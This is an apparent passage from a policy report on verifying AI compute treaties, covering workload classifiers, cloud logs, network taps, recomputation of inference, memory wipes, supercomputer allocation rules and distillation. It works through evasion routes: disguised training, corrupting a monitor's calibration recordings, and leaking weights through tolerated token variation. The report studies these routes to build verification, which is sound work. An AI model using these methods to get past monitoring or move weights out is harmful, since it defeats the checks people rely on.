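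But the tests so far cover few of the ways to cheat. The two studies tried a total of 24 kinds of disguise, some of them much alike, and in each study the same researchers designed both the disguises and the classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari changed only how standard AI software ran. They did not write their own low-level programs for the chip, which a well-funded government could do. Most of the hardware was also small, and a third telemetry study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used a single chip too. Neither classifier study included reinforcement learning, which now combines large amounts of inference with training.

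Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box case as a disaster, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Between rival governments, white-box access might be normal, because each side would want to inspect the software used to judge its data centers to make sure it neither leaks secrets nor produces false accusations. Each side would then know exactly what it had to evade. Keeping the classifier secret would make evasion harder, but the accused side would find it harder to accept the classifier.

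A cloud provider therefore seems to have the advantage when it is looking for a customer's large training run. The provider controls the readings, and a customer who rents chips by the hour pays for every slowdown. A government that owns its chips can accept the slowdown, write its own programs and study the classifier before it starts. Retraining the classifier restored detection to 100 percent in the white-box tests, but this required examples of the disguise, which a government would have strong reason to keep secret.

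## Declarations, job logs and re-running declared work

A workload classifier has to recognize training however an operator disguises it. A verifier can avoid this difficulty by requiring the operator to declare everything its chips do, then checking the declaration. Any undeclared work would then break the rules, whether it was disguised training or a weather simulation. However, the operator has to keep more records of its work and reveal more about it.

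*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and that the operator's chips did nothing else. These tasks need different evidence. Re-running a job can show that its record is false, as when an operator lists training as inference, but it can't reveal a job that has no record.

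### What cloud providers already record

Cloud providers already keep many useful records, mainly to bill customers and keep machines running. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers. They judge that a provider could probably use these records to recognize large-scale pretraining and inference and to estimate how much compute a customer used. The provider could not check the customer's code or data without looking at them directly, which providers generally promise not to do without permission.

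The table starts from their list and adds the software and content of a job.

| Record | What it suggests about the work | How it could mislead | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and billing entries | The largest run that the chips could have completed | A provider can rewrite its own log | The size and timing of projects |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked on the same job | An operator can add false traffic or send less | The layout of the system and how busy it is |
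| Software libraries and containers | Whether the job could train a model | Many libraries can do both kinds of work | The operator's tools and custom software |
| Source code and settings | What the program would do if it ran | The operator can show one program and run another | Most of its training methods |
| Inputs, outputs and weights | Whether the declared model gave the recorded answers | Hard to change if the verifier already holds hashes | Customers' data and the model itself |

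Billing entries are the easiest to use. They let a verifier calculate the maximum size of any run, though they don't show what kind of work the chips did. If a customer rents 150 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 3.8 × 10²³ half-precision operations, or about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Both totals are below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴, so the verifier can rule out a violation that used only those chips. With 1,000 chips, the half-precision maximum is 2.6 × 10²⁴, so the verifier needs more evidence.

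The scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, also records when each job ran and on which machines. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier pretraining run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between machines and little contact with the internet. Reinforcement learning would fit this description less well, since agents may search the web during rollouts.

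A list of software is weaker evidence. Operators often package a program and its libraries in a container, a file whose hash identifies the exact version. A job whose container holds only an inference engine probably isn't training a model. But PyTorch, a common AI library, can run both training and inference, and Kimpson used it for both in his tests on a single chip. Reinforcement learning also needs an inference engine, so finding one doesn't rule out training.

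Inspectors could settle more questions with source code. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with access to large amounts of code could sort jobs into permitted and forbidden ones. But the operator would reveal some of its most valuable secrets, and the inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips ran the code they had read. Baker and colleagues list confirming this as an unsolved problem when the operator may have deliberately obscured the program.

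Heim and colleagues suggest checking whether a program writes to the part of memory that holds the weights, because efficient training can hardly avoid doing so. A record of these writes would come close to the weight-change test, but providers can't observe them today. A check limited to the original weights would also miss LoRA, which trains added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

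### Forged records and spare capacity

A cloud customer can lie about its identity or plans, but Heim and colleagues consider it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the provider's count of chips and hours. A customer can change its network traffic or chip utilization only by changing the work itself, which usually slows it down. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software on them, so the provider has trouble collecting readings from inside the machine.

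These protections assume that the provider has no reason to help the customer cheat. Many leading AI companies own their data centers or have close financial ties to the companies that do, and Heim and colleagues warn that these developers and providers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A government could also order a provider to rewrite its logs. For data centers that developers own, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

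A forged log still has to agree with evidence the forger doesn't control. If the log lists 2,000 chips as switched off, a verifier's power meter should show a correspondingly lower load. If it lists a job as customer service, requests and answers should have crossed the site's outside connection. Staff who ran the real job may know the entry is false. In the EU, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity must already report their energy use and data traffic. Regulators can compare the log with those reports, although the operator supplies them too.

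*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison. Secure hardware would issue a receipt for every job. The operator would then prove that no job contributed to a forbidden run and that the receipts add up to the data center's total capacity, revealing the totals but not the underlying work.

Inference makes it hard to account for all of the chips' arithmetic capacity, because it leaves so much of it unused. A thousand H100s can perform 8.5 × 10²² half-precision operations a day. If they generate 21 billion tokens with the example model of 100 billion weights, they use 4.3 × 10²¹, or 5 percent of that. Accurate receipts could therefore still leave 95 percent of the capacity unexplained. Much of the gap is time the chips spend waiting for memory, but a hidden program that used another 20 percent of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

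To close the gap, the verifier would have to know how efficiently an honest operator could have run the declared job. Baker and colleagues also list this as an open problem.

### Comparing a chip with its own recordings

Another way to look for hidden work is the signature check. Kimpson published a test of it in November 2026. The verifier gets temporary access to the operator's chip and records its electric current during each kind of declared work. It then monitors the same chip and investigates any current that doesn't match.

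Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling, and he also recorded ordinary training and five kinds of disguised training. He fitted his detector, an isolation forest, only to declared work, using less than an hour of it. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that divide the data at random points. An unusual five-second window tends to separate from the rest after only a few divisions, which gives it a high anomaly score.

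Kimpson used a second set of recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold, choosing the score that 5 percent of the windows in that set exceeded. The monitor used the same three-in-five alarm rule as his classifier.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows for every kind of disguise, including training that ran as a second program beside inference and used the capacity that inference left spare. That case would be hard to rule out with receipts. The monitor caught the 188 hidden episodes mentioned earlier. An alarm was already on when the training began in 47 of them, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds.

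The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idle time. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chip's work looked different from what was declared, not that it was training. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time, so inspectors would have to find out what the work was.

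The recordings are the method's weakest part, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes them. An incomplete set of recordings can be easy to notice. When Kimpson used only recordings of text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

In another case, Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of the recordings he used to fit the detector, but included idling in those he used to set the threshold. The idle windows scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

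An operator could cause this failure deliberately by training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings hid the hardest to detect of the training runs beside inference. A verifier might test the monitor by running training that it should catch. Such a test would have exposed the failure with the idle recordings, since the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But with the 90 seconds of added training, the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

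Keeping the recordings current could take a lot of work. In a small exploratory test, a check based on recordings from a single day flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. An operator that serves many models would need recordings of all its declared work, and Kimpson did not measure how the amount of work grows. He used only one model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the disguise that earlier classifiers misclassified most often, a mixture of LoRA and inference.

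The signature check does not directly reveal weights, prompts or code. But the operator has to give inspectors access to its hardware and tell them what kinds of work it runs, and the recordings may contain clues about its models.

### Re-running a sample

The signature check looks at the physical effects of a job, while recomputation checks the answers it produced. For inference, the process has four steps:

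1. Devices on the data center's outside connections, called network taps, copy every input and output and calculate a hash of each piece.
2. The verifier receives the hashes at once, while the operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the data behind them to a secure computer. The data must still match the hashes.
4. The secure computer runs the declared model on the recorded inputs, compares the results with the recorded outputs and reports whether they match.

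Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the first two steps. They have not built it but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. The design also prevents the operator from hiding messages in the timing of its traffic or in fields that can hold arbitrary numbers. It fills those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither side can choose them.

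The verifier needs to re-run only a small sample:

- Chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)ᵏ, where k is the number of checks

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, no matter how many records the site produces. The verifier already has each answer, so it can process the prompt and answer together in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again. For requests of 1,500 tokens to the example model, 3,200 checks would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 40 minutes on one chip.

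Storage would probably cost more. Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator keep everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. If a busy pod of 256 chips sends 96 MB/s, as in the earlier estimate, a site with 100,000 chips would add 3.2 petabytes a day. The site would add 26 terabytes a day if it stored just the tokens, at 2 bytes each, without the extra data that services attach to them.

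The taps can also miss training inside the data center, because it may send nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of such training from leaving, and they assume that guards or cameras would prevent anyone from carrying them out. An operator could finish a forbidden model and serve it from the same building, but its answers would not match when the verifier re-ran the requests on the declared model. A matching answer does not show whether someone later uses it as training data.

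### When honest answers don't match

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch isn't necessarily evidence of cheating. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software chooses each token partly at random. If the operator records the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, the verifier can repeat those choices.

Rounding is harder to control. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on the chip and on how many requests it processes together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that repeated runs often differ even with the same seed, and one changed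 token can alter everything after it.

*DiFR* (2025) introduces a method that tolerates these small differences. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares the tokens it predicts with those the operator reported. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent, and the software picks "yes" when a random number is below 0.6. If rounding raises the probability to 60.1 percent, the choice changes once in a thousand cases. If the operator secretly uses another model that gives "yes" a probability of 65 percent, the choice changes once in 20 cases. At these rates, an honest operator would average about 0.3 mismatches over 300 tokens, and a dishonest one about 15.

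In tests, the method detected when an operator had compressed a model to 4 bits per weight. With 300 tokens of output, its AUC was above 0.999, meaning that a compressed model's output scored as more suspicious than an uncompressed model's in over 99.9 percent of comparisons. The operator does no extra computing, because its ordinary output serves as the evidence. A second version compares short fingerprints of the model's intermediate results and needs less output.

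These results are encouraging for catching a substituted model, but they are less informative about hidden training. An operator could generate every declared answer with the declared model on half its chips and train on the rest. Every answer would pass the check, so the verifier would have to notice that the declared work needed only half the hardware.

Any tolerance for mismatches could also help a cheater. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* examines attacks that smuggle out weights by changing how a model generates its answers. If a check allows one free choice per thousand tokens and each choice carries one bit, a pod that generates 385,000 tokens per second could leak about 48 bytes per second. At that rate, leaking the example model's 200 gigabytes would take more than 130 years, but leaking a 640-megabyte LoRA would take five months. A hundred pods could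 leak the LoRA in a day and a half.

Permitted training is harder to re-run than inference because each step starts from the result of the last one, so rounding differences can build up. A verifier could re-run part of a training run if the operator regularly saved the run's state. In the pretraining example, saving every 1,000 steps would divide the run into 1,000 segments, and re-running ten of them would take about 1,400 chip-days. If a tenth of the segments were false, the verifier would still miss all the false ones about a third of the time. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might design code and data to pass a partial re-run, and they call for tests that would detect this.

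Recomputation requires the operator's most sensitive data, including its model weights and its customers' conversations. The secure computer would keep this data from the verifier, but rival governments would first have to build one that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around network taps and other technical methods until there is much more progress on such problems.

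Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the secure computer. They let an operator prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an answer. One proof for a model with 13 billion weights now takes roughly 800 seconds of a chip's time. Proving a sample of 3,200 answers would therefore occupy one chip for a month, while re-running the same number on a model almost eight times larger takes 40 minutes.

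### Proof of work, proof of memory and wipes

A verifier could instead try to leave no spare capacity for hidden work. One method is proof of work, in which a chip returns an answer it could have found only by doing a certain amount of computing. Cryptocurrency mining already produces such answers, so Scher and Thiergart suggest miners could use them to prove what their chips did. Scher and Thiergart hope researchers will develop similar proofs for other jobs, including AI.

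A verifier could also keep idle chips busy with puzzles. The puzzles would reveal no secrets, but they would use electricity solely to keep the chips busy. This would be less practical on chips that serve customers, because the puzzles would compete with the service.

Filling the memory would interfere less. In a proof of memory, the verifier sends the chips random data to store and asks for randomly chosen pieces of it at unpredictable times. Random data can't be compressed, so the operator has to give up as much space as the verifier fills. If the operator moves the data elsewhere, the answers will arrive late. A computer reads its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another machine over a fast network takes one or two microseconds. The verifier would need its own timing device close to the machine to measure the difference.

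A pod of 32 H100s has 2,560 gigabytes of memory. Serving the example model might take 200 gigabytes for the weights and 800 for the stored results of users' conversations, and the verifier could fill the remaining 1,560 with random data. Training the same model takes at least 1,600 gigabytes, so it would no longer fit. But the operator could pause the service and use the 800 gigabytes to train a model with up to 50 billion weights. The verifier would also have to fill the main memory and disks of the computers that control the chips, because the operator could otherwise keep part of the training there. Honest operators would lose the spare memory that helps them handle busy periods.

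A memory wipe applies the same method to the whole pod. The verifier fills the pod's memory and disks with random data, checks that the data is there, and then lets the approved weights load again. This erases any training progress that has not left the pod. Filling the chips' memory could take tens of minutes, and the disks could take hours. A daily 30-minute wipe would take up about 2 percent of the operator's computing time. Clymer's proposal to wipe each rack every few minutes would need a faster method.

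Wipes would work best alongside a limit on network traffic. At 1 MB/s, only 86 gigabytes could leave the pod in a day, less than half of the example model's weights. A LoRA could leave in 11 minutes, but if taps recorded the traffic, the operator would have to explain the file. The operator could instead hide it in the small variations that recomputation tolerates. At 48 bytes per second, about 4 megabytes could leave this way between daily wipes, a tenth of even the smallest LoRA in the earlier example. That amount would rise in proportion to the variation that the verifier accepts. Bringing the file back in would be easier, since Cankaya and colleagues leave operators free to hide data in prompts. Nobody has tested these measures together.

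## Telling frontier training from scientific computing and small models

Universities and national laboratories use the same kinds of chips for weather forecasts, drug research and AI training, and a treaty on frontier AI would permit nearly all of this work. But hundreds or thousands of people may share one supercomputer, and many install their own software. A verifier would need to know whether a job listed as a simulation is really training a model, and whether a set of small training jobs is really one large run.

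### What shares a supercomputer

Scientific supercomputers have traditionally run simulations. A program might divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how each cell changes from one moment to the next. Rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, so most simulations use 64-bit arithmetic. AI chips are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at lower precision. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

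Other projects train small neural networks to imitate a simulation and give approximate answers much faster. Academic groups also train and fine-tune language and vision models. Science foundation models are larger and cover a whole subject, such as weather or DNA, so researchers can adapt one model to many tasks. The table compares typical versions of each kind of work.

| Work | Arithmetic | Memory | Communication | Time |
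|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Mostly 64-bit | Holds a grid or a set of particles | Frequent, mostly between neighboring parts of the grid | Hours to weeks |
| Model that imitates a simulation | 16-bit or 32-bit | Often fits on one or a few chips | Little | Hours to days |
| Academic training run | Mostly 16-bit | Fits on one or a few machines | Gradients, within a small group of chips | Hours to weeks |
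| Science foundation model | Mostly 16-bit | Spread over many chips | Gradients, among up to thousands of chips | Days to months |
| Frontier training run | 16-bit or 8-bit | Spread over many chips | Gradients, among many thousands of chips | Months |

Some jobs fall between the rows, as when a simulation uses a neural network for one part of its calculation.

Many supercomputer jobs use chips differently from pretraining. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and Austin, 2025) examined jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Memory speed limited 81 percent of the jobs, whereas pretraining keeps the arithmetic units busy. Of the jobs that requested chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55 percent never used more than half of it. A verifier could use such measurements to rule out many jobs, but these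 percentages count jobs regardless of size, so they may not hold for the few that use the most chips. Energy use would be a poor way to identify pretraining, because jobs limited by memory tended to use more energy per chip-hour than those limited by arithmetic.

A verifier could not ignore public supercomputers, because some are used to train large language models. Swiss researchers used their national supercomputer, Alps, to train Apertus, a public model released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

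### Identifying jobs from power and logs

Supercomputer centers want to know what their users run, both to save energy and to catch misuse, so researchers were classifying jobs before anyone proposed doing it for a treaty. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put a single power meter on a rack of 36 computers at the Berkeley laboratory, ran test programs that imitate scientific software, and used a classifier to identify the programs from the power readings. The best reported precision, the share of identifications that were correct, was 97 percent, but results varied widely. Of the ten programs the classifier could test, it identified three without error and recognized another only 3 percent of the time.

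Racks usually run several jobs at once, so Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate a busy rack. With recordings of ten other programs added, the classifier still identified one demanding program with about 93 percent precision. It did much worse with programs that drew steady or low power.

*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, by Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, repeated the approach with six programs run one at a time on one IBM server. It scored 98 percent on a measure that combines missed and false identifications, but 85 percent on a second set of programs divided among varying numbers of processes. A program's power signature therefore depends partly on how the user runs it. Both studies used ordinary processors and no AI programs, so they show that power draw can identify familiar software, but they don't show that it can distinguish simulation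 from training.

Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study that did include AI. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* started with about 200,000 jobs that ran in 2021 on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Software sorted about 60,000 of them into 119 groups by the shape of their power use. The remaining jobs fell into groups that were too small or too mixed to use. A second program assigned new jobs to the groups, with 93 percent accuracy for 17 groups and 86 percent for all 119.

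These groups are based on the shape of a job's power curve rather than the program it ran. Most machine-learning jobs fell into the same broad category as most aerodynamics jobs, which also drew high power throughout. The finer groups might separate the two, but the data had no labels to confirm this. The researchers also averaged power over ten-second intervals, which would hide the 2.4-second steps in the pretraining example.

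Accuracy also fell as the work on Summit changed. A classifier built from nine months of jobs was right 92 percent of the time in the following month, but only 49 percent over the following three months. Karimi and colleagues planned to look for new groups every three or four months and have a person approve each one. A treaty verifier would need similar updates, and a government could dispute every new category.

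Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used readings from the chips. They labeled 3,430 jobs and tried to tell apart 26 types of neural network from one minute of data. The best accuracy was 93 percent with a minute from the middle of each job, but 83 percent with the first minute, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data in the same way. A job on several chips produced several recordings, so some test recordings may have come from the same jobs as recordings used to build the classifier.

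Every labeled job in this study was AI training, so it is weak evidence that a classifier can separate AI from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it for that. Their own telemetry study is better evidence because it includes 65 recordings of scientific computing, such as simulations of many particles moving under gravity.

Software records offer a more direct way to answer the question. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues examined 645 programs that ran on the AI chips of two machines at Indiana University in 2022 and 2023. A panel of experts reviewed the programs and project descriptions and judged that 53 percent of the programs, accounting for 63 percent of the running time, were part of AI work.

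This method depends on informative records. Over 99 percent of the AI running time came from programs written in Python, so a log that records only "python" would not show whether a job was pretraining a model or slightly adjusting one. Users themselves had installed the software behind 73 percent of all running time, which makes a list of approved programs hard to maintain. Scripts that users submit with their jobs contain more detail. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* reports 89 percent accuracy in sorting 1.5 million jobs into high and low power use with the help of such scripts, although a high-power job could be either training or simulation.

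These studies assumed that users had nothing to hide. Copos and Peisert wanted to catch misuse but did not study deliberate evasion. Kimpson notes the same limitation in the Köhler and Karimi studies, and Rahman and Tajdari note it in the work by Tang and colleagues. A verifier can therefore use the studies' accuracy figures to estimate how often honest jobs would be misclassified, but not how often cheaters would escape detection.

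Rahman and Tajdari tested one way of disguising training as scientific calculations or cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, which had learned from other disguises, detected it at least 80 percent of the time. Training disguised as simulation still has to calculate gradients and update weights, usually in 16-bit arithmetic, while most simulations do neither and use 64-bit numbers. Rahman and Tajdari suggest also measuring how busy a chip's matrix units are. If those measurements also distinguished number formats, a job declared as a 64-bit simulation but doing mostly 16-bit work would stand out.

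### A small run or part of a large one

A small permitted run is much harder to distinguish from part of a frontier run, because the chips do the same work in both, often with the same software. The two runs differ in how many chips work together, how much computing they do in total and what the finished model is for, none of which a sensor on one chip measures.

Suppose 1,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29 days. A user could divide it into 100 jobs of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Each job would last about seven hours.

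A large training run split into a chain of jobs would not look unusual. Shared machines often limit each job to a day or two, so researchers with longer runs save the model's state at the end of one job and load it at the start of the next. If a large run were split into 100 jobs, a verifier who examined them one at a time would find 100 small runs, and could recognize the large run only by following the saved files.

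The 100 jobs could also run at the same time, under different project names, on ten chips each for 29 days. To train one model, they would have to exchange updates, which they could do over the supercomputer's internal network or through the shared file system where every job already saves its results. Records of traffic leaving the site would not show these exchanges, and with low-communication training methods, the internal traffic might not stand out either.

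The size of the machine determines how much a hidden run could achieve. The table uses the same speed per chip as above, except in the second row, which describes one of the Indiana machines. Its 256 older A100 chips would each sustain about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the same share of peak speed.

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
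| Indiana's Big Red 200 (256 A100s) | 3.6 days | 36 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000, roughly the size of Alps | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A university would have to use its whole machine for a year to reach the ceiling, and other users would certainly notice. One-tenth of the chips on a national machine could reach it in a month.

### Allocation rules

Operators of public supercomputers already ration computing time, and a treaty could build on this practice. According to Copos and Peisert, applicants to open scientific centers list the programs they expect to use and sign agreements that restrict what they may do. Such agreements don't prevent all misuse. In 2014, researchers mined cryptocurrency on one of the US National Science Foundation's supercomputers.

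A cap on each project's total chip time is the simplest rule, because the center can enforce it without knowing what the chips are doing. To be certain that a project stays below 10²² FLOP, the center has to assume that the project's chips run at full speed. For H100s at half precision, that allows about 2,800 chip-hours, or four chips for a month. If the center also had to allow for 8-bit arithmetic, the limit would be half that. Projects under the cap would need no further checks, as long as they couldn't combine their allocations.

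Most projects with larger allocations would still do far less computing than the cap assumes, so allocation records are a poor guide to actual use. Weakley and colleagues analyzed 295,470 jobs that requested AI chips and found that 53 percent never used them. In the other jobs, the chips were active 26 percent of the time on average, and even an active chip may be doing little arithmetic.

Limiting the size of each job is less useful. One of the Indiana machines allowed no more than 16 AI chips per job, so a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a single job would take about five years at the speed in the table. But 63 such jobs running together would use about 1,000 chips, so the center would also have to limit how many related jobs could run at once.

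A university computing center will have trouble deciding which jobs are related. If it adds up the computing used by each research group, a cheater can spread a run over several groups. If it combines all groups that share a member, ordinary collaborations could link much of the university and push honest projects over the limit. Adding up the jobs that contribute to the same model would be more accurate. The file system could record which job wrote each saved model and which jobs later loaded it, so that the center could keep a running total for the model even when it moves between projects. Users could hide these connections by copying or converting files, so the center would have to track those operations too.

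For large allocations, reviewers could ask for the model's size, its training data and the compute planned for each run, then compare the plan with the job records. This would affect relatively few people. On the Indiana machines, jobs with four or fewer chips accounted for most of the chip-hours. A center could therefore review every large training project while letting students and small laboratories work as they do now.

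Like a cloud provider's logs, these rules depend on the operator's honesty. If the government that owns a national supercomputer wanted to cheat, the verifier would need its own sensors and inspections.

### Exemptions for science and small models

A treaty could exempt whole machines that are too small to reach its limits in a reasonable time, which would spare many universities any monitoring. The cutoff would also have to account for post-training. Big Red 200 needs a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 36 days to reach the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³, so an exemption based on the higher figure would let its operators substantially modify a public model.

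An exemption for scientific models would be riskier, because they can be large and dangerous. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's ceiling. President Biden's executive order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

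Weather models are easier to exempt. A model that learns only from grids of temperature, pressure and wind can't write software or design a virus, and inspectors could check a sample of its training data without learning much that is secret. The exemption would have to specify the kind of data, because one based on scientific purpose could also cover a language model trained on research papers.

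## Training data produced during permitted commercial inference

An operator can pass every check on the chips it uses to serve customers, save the text those chips produce, and train a model on that text later or somewhere else. A treaty that permits inference also permits producing the text.

### How answers become training examples

The broadest category is synthetic data. A model writes problems, explanations or cleaned-up versions of existing documents, and the developer adds them to a training set. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. Much of the work is generating many tokens to get a few good ones.

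In the original form of distillation, from 2015, developers trained a smaller student model on the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigned to possible answers. Commercial services don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so developers now usually train the student to predict the teacher's text.

A developer can also have a model attempt the same problem many times, keep the attempts that pass a test, and fine-tune the model on them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says this works without a stronger model to learn from but uses compute inefficiently. The machines that serve the model could also do the inference part of reinforcement learning.

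User transcripts add real requests and often the user's reaction to the answer. The requests may be the most valuable part. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set today. A company with millions of customers receives new prompts every second.

### How much the data helps

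Early attempts at distillation were disappointing. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, increased their imitation data from 25 million to 150 million tokens and found almost no improvement in a model with 13 billion weights.

Results improved once developers had reasoning models, whose output includes the steps that lead to an answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model, R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a US mathematics exam. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one training pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of the approval threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

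OpenThoughts, an open research project, trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1.2 million examples in June 2025. The model scored 53 percent on that year's exam, about 15 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's distilled model of similar size. The best teacher was a public model with 32 billion weights that scored lower than R1 on some reasoning tests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent work, using fewer exchanges than competitors had already collected, but it gives no scores. It adds that distillation can help a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, removing dangerous topics from the data would not be enough to prevent this.

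US security agencies and AI researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes to the best Chinese models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it the core of those companies' strategy. Lambert thinks a distilled dataset is only the start of a long process, and that its share of the gains is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* agrees, and notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with no distilled examples to start from.

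The skeptics' case is persuasive when companies can do as much reinforcement learning as they like. A treaty that capped post-training would remove that alternative, and distillation would then matter more because a small run can produce a large gain.

### Why the chips look the same

A serving chip does the same work whether the customer deletes the answer or somebody adds it to a training set. It runs the same program with the same weights, so power meters, current probes and workload classifiers would record the same signals. Recomputation would find no discrepancy, because the declared model did produce the answer. A network limit would let the text through, as it should for any service, and a memory wipe would happen after the text had left.

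A large service also produces far more text than fine-tuning needs. At the rate assumed earlier for the example model, a fleet of 100,000 H100s would generate about 2.1 trillion tokens a day. The table compares this with the sizes of some training sets. The first is the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model. Interconnects gives its size as 20 billion tokens and describes a set ten times larger as very reasonable.

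| Training set | Tokens | Share of one day's output | Compute to train the example model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning set | 20 billion | 1% | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| A set ten times larger | 200 billion | 10% | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pretraining set in the earlier example | 10 trillion | Nearly five full days | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The fleet would produce the equivalent of the first set in about 14 minutes. At 2 bytes per token, the file would be 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

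Many conversations are too repetitive or too easy to be much use in training a strong model. If only one token in a hundred were useful, collecting 20 billion useful ones would take about a day. The operator could therefore get enough data for fine-tuning by diverting 1 percent of the output, if it chose that 1 percent well.

The last column shows that a limit on training would still have some effect. Training the example model on the first set would just exceed the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, and training it on the second would exceed the treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. A student model with 10 billion weights would need a tenth as much compute, so its developer could train it on the first set without approval.

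### The campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies said in 2026 that competitors had already collected training data on this scale through commercial services. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access in China and accuses several Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts. Its first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), reported more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts.

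The table combines that February disclosure with the larger counts Anthropic published in September. The last column applies the rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects used for the February figures.

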